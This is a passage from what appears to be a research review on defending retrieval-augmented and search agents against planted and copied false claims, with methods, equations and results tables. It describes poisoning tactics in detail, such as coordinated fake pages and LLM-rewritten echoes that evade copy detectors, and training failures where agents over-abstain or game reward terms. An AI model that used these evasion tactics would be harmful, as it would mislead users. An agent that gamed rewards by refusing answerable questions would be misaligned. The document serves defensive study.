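*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied the general idea to the web at Google. It used 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from web pages to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages, based on how many of their facts appeared to be false. Because the extraction software can misread a correct page, the model estimates extraction errors and the source's own errors together. It recovered the true reliabilities in artificial data, and people who checked a sample of the web results found that the method worked.

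Unlike TrustRank, this method could give an unlinked county register a good score if its records matched facts found elsewhere. However, it has little evidence for scoring a page whose facts appear nowhere else.

Coordinated pages can turn the method against honest sources. Suppose two honest sites and three sites run by the hotel each answer the same ten questions, including one about the singer's birthplace. The honest sites both get the birthplace right, but each gets one other question wrong, and not the same one. The hotel's sites copy the correct answers to the other nine questions and give the hotel's town as the birthplace. All five sites therefore get nine of the ten questions right.

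In the first round, the majority is right on nine questions, but the hotel's town wins the tenth by three votes to two. The hotel's sites each match all ten majority answers, and the honest sites each match eight. If the software caps reliability at 0.99, the hotel's town gets a weight of 13.8 in the next round and McComb gets 2.8, and these weights stay the same in further rounds.

Shared mistakes can reveal copying, because independent sources rarely make the same ones. But the hotel's sites share only one mistake, and software that has marked that mistake as true won't detect any. Scoring sites against known answers, as described earlier, doesn't rely on agreement between sites, but it still wouldn't catch a site that is accurate except on the one fact its owner has a reason to falsify.

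### Rating individual facts

A language model can also rate a claim from what it already knows. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, do this for individual facts rather than whole pages. Their method is for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and a language model answers from them. It has five steps:

1. A language model breaks each document into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Britney Spears, was born in, McComb).
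2. A model rates the credibility of each triple from 0 to 10. It considers whether the subject and object exist, then whether the stated relation between them holds. In one example, the triple makes Albert Einstein the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, in 1921. Einstein and the prize are real, but the relation is false.
3. Software combines the question with the facts chosen so far to form a query, and scores each triple as α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility, where relevance measures how closely the triple matches the query in meaning.
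4. A model picks the next fact from the highest-scoring triples, or decides that it has enough. The software keeps several chains of facts in play and drops the least probable.
5. The surviving chains go to the model that writes the answer.

Jiang and colleagues added false documents to three sets of multi-hop questions and tested 1,000 questions from each. The table shows exact-match percentages for answers written by Llama 3 8B. "Perfect scores" are credibility scores that separate true documents from false ones without error, and "estimated scores" come from a language model.

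| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, no false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary RAG, one false document | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Removing low-scoring documents, estimated scores | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG, estimated scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG, perfect scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

With perfect reliability scores, ReliableRAG outperforms ordinary RAG even when ordinary RAG is given no false documents. Some of its advantage must therefore come from arranging facts into chains, which would also help on clean documents. With estimated reliability scores, it beats simply removing suspicious documents by 1.7 points on HotpotQA, which could be chance, and by 4 to 7 points on the other two datasets. A second version, which assembles the final text differently, gets only 32.3 on HotpotQA with estimated reliability scores,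 worse than removing the documents.

The credibility ratings seem to rest on what the rating model remembers. That works for facts about Einstein, but people often use a search agent to find facts that a model hasn't learned. For those, the rating model can judge only whether a triple is plausible, and a triple that gives the hotel's town as a birthplace is plausible. The scoring formula also lets high relevance make up for low credibility, a weakness it shares with the trust-scored router in the previous section.

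### Spreading trust between documents

Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, return to agreement between documents but anchor it with human ratings. Their system, TrustPropRAG, gives each document i a trust score t_i between 0 and 1. It links documents that come from the same source or support each other, and marks pairs that contradict each other. A smaller model trained to recognise support and contradiction finds these relations. The software then chooses the trust scores that minimise

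Σ w_ij (t_i − t_j)² over linked pairs
+ Σ w_ij (t_i + t_j − 1)² over contradictory pairs
+ λ Σ (t_i − y_i)² over rated documents

where w_ij is the confidence in each relation, and y_i is close to 1 for a document that people rated reliable and close to 0 for one they rated unreliable. The first line gives linked documents similar scores, and the second stops contradictory documents from both scoring high. When a query arrives, the software ranks documents by 0.6 × trust + 0.4 × relevance and shows the model the top five with their scores.

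The birthplace example shows why ratings are needed to determine which sources are credible. Suppose the collection contains the birth register, an encyclopaedia page that supports it, and eight hotel articles that support one another and contradict both. If every relation has a confidence of 1 and there are no ratings, scores of 0.9 for the register and encyclopaedia and 0.1 for the hotel's articles reduce the sum to zero. Swapping the scores also gives zero, because both assignments satisfy every relation.

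The starting values then decide the outcome. TrustPropRAG calculates each document's starting value by subtracting its number of contradictions from its number of supporting relations, which gives 7 − 2 = 5 for each hotel article and 1 − 8 = −7 for the register. Rescaled to between 0.1 and 0.9, these become 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is already zero, so the scores don't change. A single correct rating of the register would reverse all ten scores, but a single dishonest rating in the hotel's favour would confirm them.

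Li and Chen tested the system on 300 questions from each of three datasets and added false documents for half of the questions. They simulated ratings for 30% of the documents. The table gives results for two of the datasets, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers.

| Version | Exact match | True documents in top five |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 0.31 | 51% |
| Ratings applied only to rated documents | 0.36 | 62% |
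| Ratings spread through support and contradiction | 0.44 | 79% |
| Same, with source groups | 0.49 | 92% |

The third row is good evidence that spreading the ratings helps. The last row is harder to interpret because these two datasets don't record where documents came from. Li and Chen simulated the source groups, following Hwang and colleagues, who simulated sources of varying reliability in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2025). Li and Chen never put a true document and a false one in the same group, so each group indirectly reveals which documents are false. This differs from a real site that accepts contributions, where accurate and planted pages appear together.

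TrustPropRAG also beat the best competing method by 0.03 to 0.11 in exact match, but the competing methods had no ratings. TrustPropRAG still improved accuracy when 40% of the ratings were wrong. Those errors were random, whereas an attacker would target the pages that matter most.

The method compares every pair of documents, which took between 10 and 18 minutes for collections of about 1,000. The number of pairs grows with the square of the collection's size, so the method wouldn't work on Search-R1's 21 million passages. An agent could build the graph from only the pages it had fetched, but few or none of those pages would have ratings.

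### Copies that look like confirmation

Both the log-odds rule and truth discovery go wrong when they count copies as separate sources, and copies are common even where nobody intends to deceive. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles for near-duplicates and linked 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contains only about 28% of the full collection. In 150 linked pairs that the paper classified, the most common reasons for the match were a shared news-agency story (52 pairs) and shared ownership (40). Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

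They then tested whether judge models count copies as confirmation. Four models saw 80 false claims about invented people, supported by one or more reports from invented outlets, and had to judge each one true or false. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted.

| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 different wordings | 3 copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
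| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

The two smaller models accepted claims far more often after three identical reports than after one, and a note explaining that the reports were reprints made no significant difference. Llama 3.2 seems to respond to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from a single outlet. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so extra copies could barely raise its acceptance rate.

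Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note but did not follow the log-odds rule. If three copies count as one source, it should accept these claims about as often as it does with a single report (64% of the time). It accepted none. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones throughout, so the note probably made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true reports as well. When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is more reasonable.

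These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may count better. But related studies have found similar problems. Naphade (2026) used 1,635 controversial questions in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* and found that paraphrases of one argument can persuade a model more than distinct arguments do. According to Yang and colleagues, *Evidence Laundering* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that research agents treat paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support, much as trained search agents treat echoes.

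Zhou and colleagues respond with a provenance gate, a filter that groups pages built on the same template and counts each group as one source. The gate applies the last row of the log-odds table, and it reduced the effect. Yang and colleagues point out that the gate works only if the copies share a template. The hotel could evade it by having eight people write the articles, or by asking a language model for eight different structures.

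Filters that look for similar text can also remove too much. Yang and colleagues tested one such filter, TrustRAG, with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. On one of their two test sets, the filter reduced deference to eight false echoes from 57.1% to 20.5%, but accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 9.1% because removing the echoes doesn't supply the missing evidence. When the eight echoes gave the right answer, the filter cut accuracy from 51.7% to 25.1%. The log-odds rule would instead keep one passage from each cluster of similar ones and give it the weight of a single source.

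### Why the text alone can't settle it

Detecting copies by their wording works only when the copier leaves most of the wording unchanged. Metales and colleagues used near-duplicate detection software that caught 92% of reprints without the original's agency credit, first line and final third, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten, regardless of which of three models was used.

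They therefore tried a test based on names. A reporter who gathers information separately usually mentions some people, places or organisations that an earlier report doesn't, while a rewrite adds few. The test separated the rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17% of ordinary articles that drew on the same source.

Combining both tests still helped a good deal. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the judge only one report from each group of suspected copies. Without this filtering, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the lies. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the lies were spread through plain copies, 14% through rewrites, and 34% through rewrites with invented details. It also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. Llama 3.2 improved by a similar amount against lies but accepted 10 points fewer true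 claims. Outlets that agree to publish the same lie without copying one another remain an unsolved problem.

Bara proves that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose two reports, each from a source that is right 70% of the time, support the same claim. The claim has a 70% probability of being true if the second report is a copy of the first, and 84.5% if the two are independent. The agent reads the same text in both cases, so any single probability it gives must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them. Reading the text better can't remove this error, because the agent would still not know where the second report came from.

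Bara also tested how much the mistake matters by having a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue. A simple method combined the model's reports as if they were independent and produced ranges meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 94.0% of the time with one report per company, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports drawn from the same memo. When each of 16 reports had its own memo, the simple method did as well as one that was given the source of each report. In a separate test, a filter based on similar wording responded strongly to changes in style but hardly at all to a fourfold change in the number of original memos.

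### What counts as independent

If wording can't show independence, the agent needs a record of where each claim came from. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) uses such a record to define independence for agents with long-term memory. It traces each item back to its roots, which are documents or observations that derive from nothing else in the record. Two items are independent if each has at least one recognised root and they share no roots.

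The definition requires at least one root because a page with no traceable origin shares no origin with any other page, and would otherwise count as independent of all of them. The hotel's eight articles can't corroborate anything under this definition, since none of them leads back to a recognised source. The birth register and an interview with the singer's mother can corroborate each other.

Medical research shows why independence has to be defined by the underlying evidence rather than the publication. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) counts medical evidence as independent only if it comes from a different study, trial or group of participants. A follow-up paper or subgroup analysis of the same trial doesn't qualify, even if it has its own authors and journal. The paper finds that language models give such evidence too much credit and that, according to its title, recognising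 the connection isn't enough to solve this.

Separate roots still don't guarantee independence. Bara notes that two datasets may sample the same population and two documents may share an unrecorded source. *GraphEcho* (2026), which tests agents that read evidence from a graph, treats each scientific abstract as a separate origin but acknowledges that this doesn't make the studies statistically independent.

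The definition can also be too strict. If an encyclopaedia article uses the birth register and the interview, while a biography uses only the interview, the two fail the test because they share a root, even though the article adds evidence from the register. Bara's formula for partly dependent reports handles such cases better, but it needs an estimate of ρ.

The main obstacle for a search agent is that web pages rarely record their origins and can misstate them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing authenticates the claim. He and Yu avoid the problem by assuming an authenticated record. Their rules blocked all 19 unsafe statements in a set of 24 test cases, but He and Yu wrote the cases by hand and used no language model or search engine in the test.

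### From weights to a reward

A developer could reward an agent for the total weight of evidence behind a correct answer, measured by adding the log odds of each source's reliability. Suppose one rollout finds McComb in the birth register, with a reliability of 0.9, and another finds it on eight copies of a fan page, with a reliability of 0.6. If every page counts separately, the first rollout scores 2.20 and the second 3.24, so GRPO would reinforce collecting copies. If the eight copies count as one source, the second rollout scores only 0.41. Bara makes the general point that a system that rewards agreement without identifying its cause can end up rewarding dependence between sources.

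In a developer-generated training collection, the origin of every page is known, so the software can calculate this term exactly. On the live web, the software would need a copy detector, and the agent would get the most reward from copies that the detector misses, such as pages rewritten by a language model.

Another approach is to have the agent state a probability along with its answer, which requires neither reliability scores nor records of origin. The reward subtracts the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent minimises its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes. In the earlier example, an agent that counts eight copies as eight sources gives the correct answer, McComb, 26% and would lose 0.55, while one that counts them as a single source gives it 86% and would lose 0.02. Like an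 outcome reward, this reward can teach the agent to discount copies only if copies in the training data are often wrong.

Both rewards are hypothetical. None of the methods in this research trains a search agent on a score that combines reliability and independence. ReliableRAG, TrustPropRAG and the provenance gate all work while the system runs and leave the model unchanged. Of the nine earlier approaches in Yang and colleagues' comparison, some deal with echoes and others train the agent, but none does both.

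The closest trained model to this approach is CAG, a 2024 model that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison. Its developers fine-tuned it on worked examples, rather than with a reward, to take account of credibility labels attached to documents. It answers from documents that other software supplies, so it can't learn where to search. EchoSpec trains a search agent to get past echoes, but its reward checks whether the agent retrieved a known primary passage and doesn't estimate how reliable any source is.

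## Training on search results seeded with false claims

A developer can train an agent to resist false pages without scoring any source. The developer plants false claims in the collection the agent searches during training, leaves the true evidence in place, and rewards correct answers as before. An agent that accepts the first page it reads will then often answer wrongly and earn less reward.

Suppose four rollouts of the birthplace question run on a clean collection and all answer McComb. Their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from them. If the developer adds the hotel's eight articles, three rollouts might stop after one search and name the hotel's town, while the fourth goes on to check the birth register. The rewards would then be 0, 0, 0 and 1, and GRPO would give the fourth rollout an advantage of 1.73.

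Training on search results seeded with false claims works only if the agent can still find the right answer. In the SOAR experiment by Huang and colleagues, the agent couldn't find the right answers to the corrupted questions, so training rewarded it for relying on memory. The developer also has to know the right answer after every change. According to *SearchGym* (2026), when training answers don't match the collection, agents lose reward for correct reasoning and gain it for made-up answers that happen to match the reference, and training can become unstable and collapse.

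### Unhelpful results and altered queries

An early method made search results worse without making them false. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, replaced the search engine with a language model that writes five short documents for each query, partly to avoid paying for hundreds of thousands of real searches. The model's prompt includes the question, its answer and an instruction to write either "useful" or "noisy" documents. At step i of m, the probability of noisy documents is

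p_i = p_s + (p_e − p_s) × (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1)

where p_s and p_e are the starting and final probabilities and b is normally 4. Halfway through training, b^(i/m) is 2, so the probability has covered only a third of the distance from p_s to p_e. Most of the noise therefore arrives late, after the agent has learned the basics of searching.

A noisy document lacks the information needed to answer the query, but it needn't contain a false claim. An agent can learn from such documents to search again when the results are useless, but a poisoned result looks useful, so it may not trigger another search. In the earlier audit of seven released agents, ZeroSearch had the highest deference at eight echoes. Training with noise evidently didn't protect the agent much, though this result doesn't show that the noise made it more likely to accept false claims.

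*RE-Searcher* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to state a goal before each search and then say whether the results met it. A judge model checks each of these assessments, and each correct one adds 0.1 to the reward. Without this bonus, the assessments were right only about half the time. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained with the bonus averaged 0.449 exact match across seven question sets, compared with 0.431 for Search-R1.

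To test robustness, Fu and colleagues deleted, added or replaced one word in the agent's first query and counted how many right answers became wrong. The share of answers lost was 8.57 percentage points lower for RE-Searcher than for a Search-R1 agent of the same size. This tests recovery from a bad query, because the search results are genuine. If the agent's goal were to find the singer's birthplace, the hotel's article would appear to meet that goal, and the judge would probably mark it as met.

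### Five changes to the collection

EchoSpec is a more direct attempt to train agents against false claims. Yang and colleagues start with 3,968 multi-hop questions for which they know the answer, the primary passage that states it and the articles that lead to that passage. They then change the collection in five ways. The last column shows the response each change would require for the birthplace question.

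| Change | What the software does | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Adds paraphrases of the primary passage | McComb |
| False echoes | Adds one to eight unsupported statements of a wrong answer | McComb |
| True echoes | Adds the same statements with the right answer | McComb |
| Rewrite | Edits the primary passage to give another answer | The other town |
| Delete | Hides the primary passage and related passages that give the answer | Abstain |

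To check a deletion, the software searches for the answer in several ways, hides any related passage that still gives it, and repeats this for up to four rounds. It discards the question if the answer keeps turning up.

Together the changes rule out several simple strategies. An agent that always answers from memory fails when the software rewrites the passage, one that never abstains fails when the software deletes it, and one that always abstains fails in every other case. Accepting every echo or rejecting every echo also fails, because some are true and some are false.

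The true and false echoes share wording, which should stop the agent from judging them by style. Yang and colleagues checked this with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. It scored 0.60–0.68 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the wording still gave a weak clue.

Writing style is a stronger clue for telling echoes from primary evidence, because echoes are bare statements while the primary passage comes from a Wikipedia article. An agent could therefore do well by learning to trust text that reads like an encyclopaedia, which an attacker can write. The rewritten passages also train the agent to accept an altered answer when it appears in the primary passage. This makes sense in an experiment where that passage defines the right answer, but in practice the agent could believe a vandalised Wikipedia page.

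### Guided demonstrations

The untrained model rarely searches past the echoes, so reinforcement learning alone would have little good behaviour to strengthen. Yang and colleagues therefore begin with demonstrations from a larger, 32-billion-parameter model. Its prompt includes a temporary list of the articles that lead to the evidence, with instructions to search for the people and things in the question instead of the claimed answer, and to continue until it confirms the answer or runs out of searches. Without this help, echoes mislead the larger model about as often as they mislead the smaller one.

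Software keeps a demonstration only if it meets three conditions:

1. The model retrieved the primary passage and answered correctly, or searched at least three times before abstaining when the evidence was missing.
2. It searched for a listed article only after the article's title had appeared in the question or in an earlier result.
3. Its reasoning never mentioned the note.

The second condition matters because the trained agent won't have the note, so a demonstration that went straight to the right article would teach it to guess. After filtering, 3,582 demonstrations remained, nearly half of them on the unchanged collection. The software then removed the note and trained the smaller model to imitate the searches.

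The trained agent shows the intended behaviour on the earlier question about William Flannery's employer. Its first search returns planted passages that give 1890 and an article that describes Flannery as an architect for William Randolph Hearst. The agent then looks up Hearst's biography, searches for when he entered publishing, and finds 1887 in the article about him.

### The reward and its threshold

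The second stage trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question six times on the unchanged collection and six times on a changed version. The main reward is as follows.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, primary passage retrieved | 1 |
| Abstention when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Right answer, primary passage not retrieved | α = 0.25 |
| Abstention when the evidence is available | 0 |
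| Wrong answer, or any answer when the evidence is missing | −λ = −0.1 |

A right answer earns less if the agent hasn't retrieved the primary passage. This evidence gate stops the agent from earning the full reward by repeating a true echo. A separate search bonus adds 0.3 for retrieving the primary passage and up to 0.15 for retrieving the articles that lead to it. The agent gets this bonus whatever it answers, so the bonus encourages searching without affecting whether the agent then answers or abstains.

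Suppose the agent has retrieved the primary passage and its answer has probability p of being right. Leaving out the search bonus, its expected reward from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so the agent should answer when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 9.1% (0.1 / 1.1) with λ = 0.1 and 50% with λ = 1. With λ = 0, any chance of being right justifies an answer, as with an ordinary outcome reward. λ = 1 suits a developer who considers a wrong answer as harmful as a right answer is useful. The value that Yang and colleagues use still encourages answers that are probably wrong.

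If the agent hasn't retrieved the primary passage, a right answer earns only 0.25, and the threshold rises to λ / (α + λ) = 0.1 / 0.35, or 28.6%. This calculation assumes that the evidence is in the collection, but it may be missing if the agent has searched without success. If the agent estimates a 10% chance that it is missing, abstaining has an expected reward of 0.1, and the agent should answer only if its overall chance of being right is above (0.1 + 0.1) / 0.35, or 57%. The reward for abstaining correctly discourages guessing even with no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), since the threshold would still be 0.1 / 0.25, or 40%.

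### Why the standard deviation cancels λ

The threshold describes what the agent should do to maximise its expected reward. Standard GRPO doesn't preserve this incentive, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

Consider six rollouts of an answerable question, two that abstain and four that give a wrong answer. Leaving out the search bonus, their rewards are 0, 0, −λ, −λ, −λ and −λ. The mean is −2λ/3, so each abstention is 2λ/3 above it and each wrong answer is λ/3 below it. The average squared deviation is

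(2 × 4λ²/9 + 4 × λ²/9) / 6 = 2λ²/9

and its square root is about 0.471λ. Dividing by this cancels λ.

| λ | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of abstaining | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.067 | 0.047 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| 1 | −0.667 | 0.471 | 1.41 | −0.71 |

In such a group, even a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. A fully rewarded right answer in a group with five wrong ones has an advantage of 2.24, and an abstention in the first group gets nearly two-thirds as much reinforcement. When Yang and colleagues used standard GRPO with λ = 0.1, the model was abstaining on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps.

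They solve this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With λ = 0.1, each abstention in the first group has an advantage of 0.067, compared with 0.92 for the right answer in the second. The developer's choice of λ now affects how strongly training favours abstention.

Subtracting the mean still gives no signal when all six rollouts repeat the false claim. Yang and colleagues tried a baseline that added 35% of the average reward on the unchanged collection to 65% of the average on the corrupted one. If the rollouts average 1 on the unchanged collection and all earn −0.1 on the corrupted one, each corrupted rollout gets an advantage of −0.385. This would discourage the shared mistake, but it gave no clear improvement. With the mixed baseline, deference was 12.8% instead of 14.3% at one echo, and 31.5% instead of 28.9% at eight. They left it out of the standard version.

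### Results

The table shows percentages for Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,114 test questions from the earlier audit. The last three rows show versions of EchoSpec with one part of the reward removed.

| Training | Deference, 1 echo | Deference, 8 echoes | Reached primary evidence, 8 echoes | Correct, 8 echoes | Abstained when evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 49.2 |
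| Exact-match reward | 35.2 | 67.7 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Second stage only | 45.4 | 69.4 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 32.5 |
| Demonstrations only | 20.8 | 47.2 | 21.0 | 13.9 | 33.1 |
| EchoSpec | 14.3 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 37.6 |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 12.9 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 19.5 | 20.6 |
| No evidence gate (α = 1) | 16.8 | 31.1 | 26.5 | 16.9 | 39.6 |
| No search bonus | 16.2 | 29.1 | 26.2 | 15.8 | 40.7 |

EchoSpec cut deference at eight echoes to about half the untrained model's rate. It also reduced deference in two other models, from 62.5% to 30.4% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 70.0% to 30.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. The improvement carried over to two search engines that the agent hadn't used in training, where deference was 29.4% and 25.1%.

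EchoSpec still answered only 16.7% of questions correctly at eight echoes, partly because the questions are hard. It answered only 27.3% correctly on the unchanged collection. Search-R1's accuracy fell much further, from 26.3% to 6.8%. But EchoSpec reached the primary evidence in only about a quarter of its attempts at eight echoes. Showing it five passages per query instead of three raised that share to 34.8% and its accuracy to 20.2%.

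Deference is a useful measure only alongside accuracy, because a system can also achieve low deference by refusing to answer. One defence, in which several models debate the retrieved documents, had a deference rate of 7.4% at one echo. But it abstained on 76% of questions even when the collection was unchanged, and it answered only 2.8% correctly at eight echoes.

EchoSpec seems to have improved how the agent weighs evidence, as well as how often it finds it. When the agent trained with EchoSpec had retrieved the primary passage, its deference at eight echoes was 5.6% on one test set and 13.0% on the other. The comparable rates were 31% for the untrained model and 34% for the model trained with exact match. The comparison is rough because each agent retrieved the primary passage for a different set of questions.

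### Unfamiliar false claims and ordinary questions

The 28.9% average combines two test sets with very different results. Deference was 19.0% when the false claims came from the same language model as the training claims, and 38.8% when they came from a different model. The untrained model's rates on the same two sets were 57.1% and 60.5%, so harder questions probably don't explain most of the gap.

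Most of the gap comes from attempts in which the agent never reached the primary evidence. When the writing model was familiar, the agent deferred in 31.9% of these attempts and abstained in 30.6%. With an unfamiliar writing model, those rates were 57.0% and 15.2%. The agent seems to have learned, in part, to abstain when it recognises the phrasing of the training claims. A new attacker will probably write differently, so 38.8% is the better guide to how EchoSpec would perform in practice.

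This caution reduces the number of correct answers. Across seven standard question sets, EchoSpec answered 34.9% of all questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. EchoSpec attempted about 74% of the questions and got 46.4% of those right, while Search-R1 got 43.6% of the same ones right. Search-R1 was wrong on 77.9% of the questions that EchoSpec declined, so most refusals probably avoided an error, but Search-R1 answered the other 22.1% correctly.

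EchoSpec also benefits less than Search-R1 from copies of true claims. With eight true echoes, it answered 43–44% of questions correctly on the two test sets, compared with 51–63% for Search-R1. Most copied claims on the web are probably true, so users would notice this difference more often than the protection against false claims.

The trained Qwen agent abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and on 27.8% when it was intact. That gap of about 10 points is no larger than the largest gap among the agents in the audit. Llama-3.1-8B did much better, with rates of 52.5% and 25.0%. When the evidence was missing for a question about Colin Kaepernick's preferred childhood nickname, EchoSpec made three different searches, found no support for an answer and abstained, while the model trained with an exact-match reward invented a nickname.

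### What each part of the training contributed

The demonstrations are essential to these results. With reinforcement learning alone, deference at eight echoes stayed at 69.4%, and the agent rarely reached the evidence. Training on demonstrations alone lowered deference to 47.2%, and adding reinforcement learning lowered it by another 18 points. The quality of the demonstrations also matters. When the 7-billion-parameter model produced its own demonstrations, with the same kind of note, deference was 51.5% after both stages.

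The special reward terms contributed much less. Removing any one of the penalty, the evidence gate or the search bonus left deference at eight echoes between 29% and 31%, compared with 32.4% for the full method with the same random seed. Yang and colleagues trained each reduced version only once, and the full method's rate varied by about 4.5 points across three runs. There is therefore no sign that removing any one term weakens resistance to false echoes.

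The penalty mainly affects abstention. Removing it reduced abstention on questions with missing evidence from 39.6% in the matching full run to 20.6%. It also reduced the share of the agent's answers that were correct on the standard question sets from 48.4% to 42.3%. In further runs without demonstrations, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention on questions with missing evidence from 31.3% to 44.9% and reduced accuracy on the unchanged collection from 24.7% to 20.9%.

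The other two reward terms, the gate and the search bonus, may help in narrower circumstances. With eight true echoes, the agent trained with the gate reached the primary evidence 31.3% of the time on average, compared with 26.3% in the single run without it. The gate was designed for this case, in which an agent could otherwise earn full reward by repeating an echo. The search bonus seemed to help when the smaller model produced its own demonstrations, where removing the bonus raised deference from 51.5% to 56.0%.

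These results suggest that training on corrupted collections, after good demonstrations, matters more than any one reward term concerned with evidence. They don't show that a plain outcome reward would be enough. Yang and colleagues report no run that removes all three terms at once, which would test whether the terms can substitute for one another. The researchers also report no run that follows the demonstrations with reinforcement learning on only the unchanged collection, so we can't tell how much the corruption adds at that stage.

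### Known evidence and the live web

EchoSpec needs questions whose primary evidence is already known, because it uses this information to guide the demonstrations, delete the evidence and calculate the reward. HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the two question sets used for training, identify the relevant Wikipedia passages. A developer training an agent on product recommendations would have to decide what counts as primary evidence, and often no single page would settle the question.

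The agent also can't see which site a passage came from, so it can't learn that a county register is more reliable than a hotel. It can still learn to look for evidence beyond an unsupported claim. EchoSpec therefore trains resistance to one kind of false claim, but not judgement of source credibility.

Yang and colleagues didn't test EchoSpec on the live web, where rankings change, publishers optimise pages for search engines and attackers can compromise good sources. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* provides a test environment closer to the live web. Searches return only titles, addresses and dates, and the agent must choose which pages to open. Each task has a clean version and three poisoned versions, which have the same number of planted pages but differ in sophistication. Testing EchoSpec in this environment could show whether it resists pages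 that look like good evidence, and whether it avoids opening bad pages or only rejects them after reading.

Training could also include more realistic deceptions. *MetaResearcher* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an artificial web with fabricated journal articles, credible experts who contradict one another, and otherwise accurate pages with one false paragraph. Some documents would change over time, for example when a journal retracts a paper. The proposed reward combines correctness with terms for efficient searching, self-correction and varied use of tools, but has no separate term for source credibility. The efficiency term might discourage the extra searches that checking requires. Yu and colleagues describe their experiments as planned, so there is no evidence yet that the design works.

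### Abstention rewards that depend on the question

EchoSpec applies the same penalty to every wrong answer. AWA-RL, one of the agents in the earlier audit, instead varies the reward for abstaining according to how hard each question is for the model. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, first estimate p, the share of attempts at a question that an earlier version of the agent gets right. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention has a base reward of

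1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1, and p is never set below 5%. Lower values of γ make abstaining less attractive.

| Estimated success rate | Abstention reward, γ = 1 | Abstention reward, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

If the estimate is correct, answering has an expected reward of p. With γ = 1, the agent should answer when p is above 50%. With γ = 0.2, the threshold is about 25%. EchoSpec's formula would give the same threshold with λ = 1/3 for an agent that has found the evidence.

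The program also compares the share of rollouts that abstain with the share expected from the estimates. If too many abstain, it reduces the reward for abstaining, which falls to −1 if they all do. If too few abstain, it increases the reward. For example, if the expected share is 30%, the actual share is 65% and the base reward is 0.24, the adjusted reward is −0.38. Abstaining then has a lower reward than a wrong answer until the abstention rate falls.

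This approach improved reliability on three sets of multi-hop questions. With γ = 0.2, an agent that had first learned from demonstrations answered 52.9% of all questions correctly, down from 55.2% without an abstention reward, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. A fixed abstention reward of 0.2 did worse than γ = 0.2 on both measures, at 48.8% and 64.9%.

Without demonstrations, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining led the agent to abstain on 99.9% of questions. This is probably partly because Zhang and colleagues use GRPO, which normalises rewards within each group. When a group has no right answers, an abstention worth 0.05 gets the same advantage as one worth 0.5, and an untrained agent often produces such groups. Demonstrations give the agent enough early successes for training to reinforce right answers too.

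Zhang and colleagues didn't train AWA-RL on planted claims, and the earlier audit found that it resists them poorly. Training an agent to abstain when it can't find an answer doesn't clearly teach it to abstain when the hotel's articles provide one. The estimates of p also come from ordinary search results, so they would be too high for a question that someone has since targeted with false pages.

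Zhang and colleagues also warn that an abstention reward based on past success could lead the agent to refuse questions more often when they concern minority cultures or topics discussed mainly in less common languages, because models often know less about these subjects.

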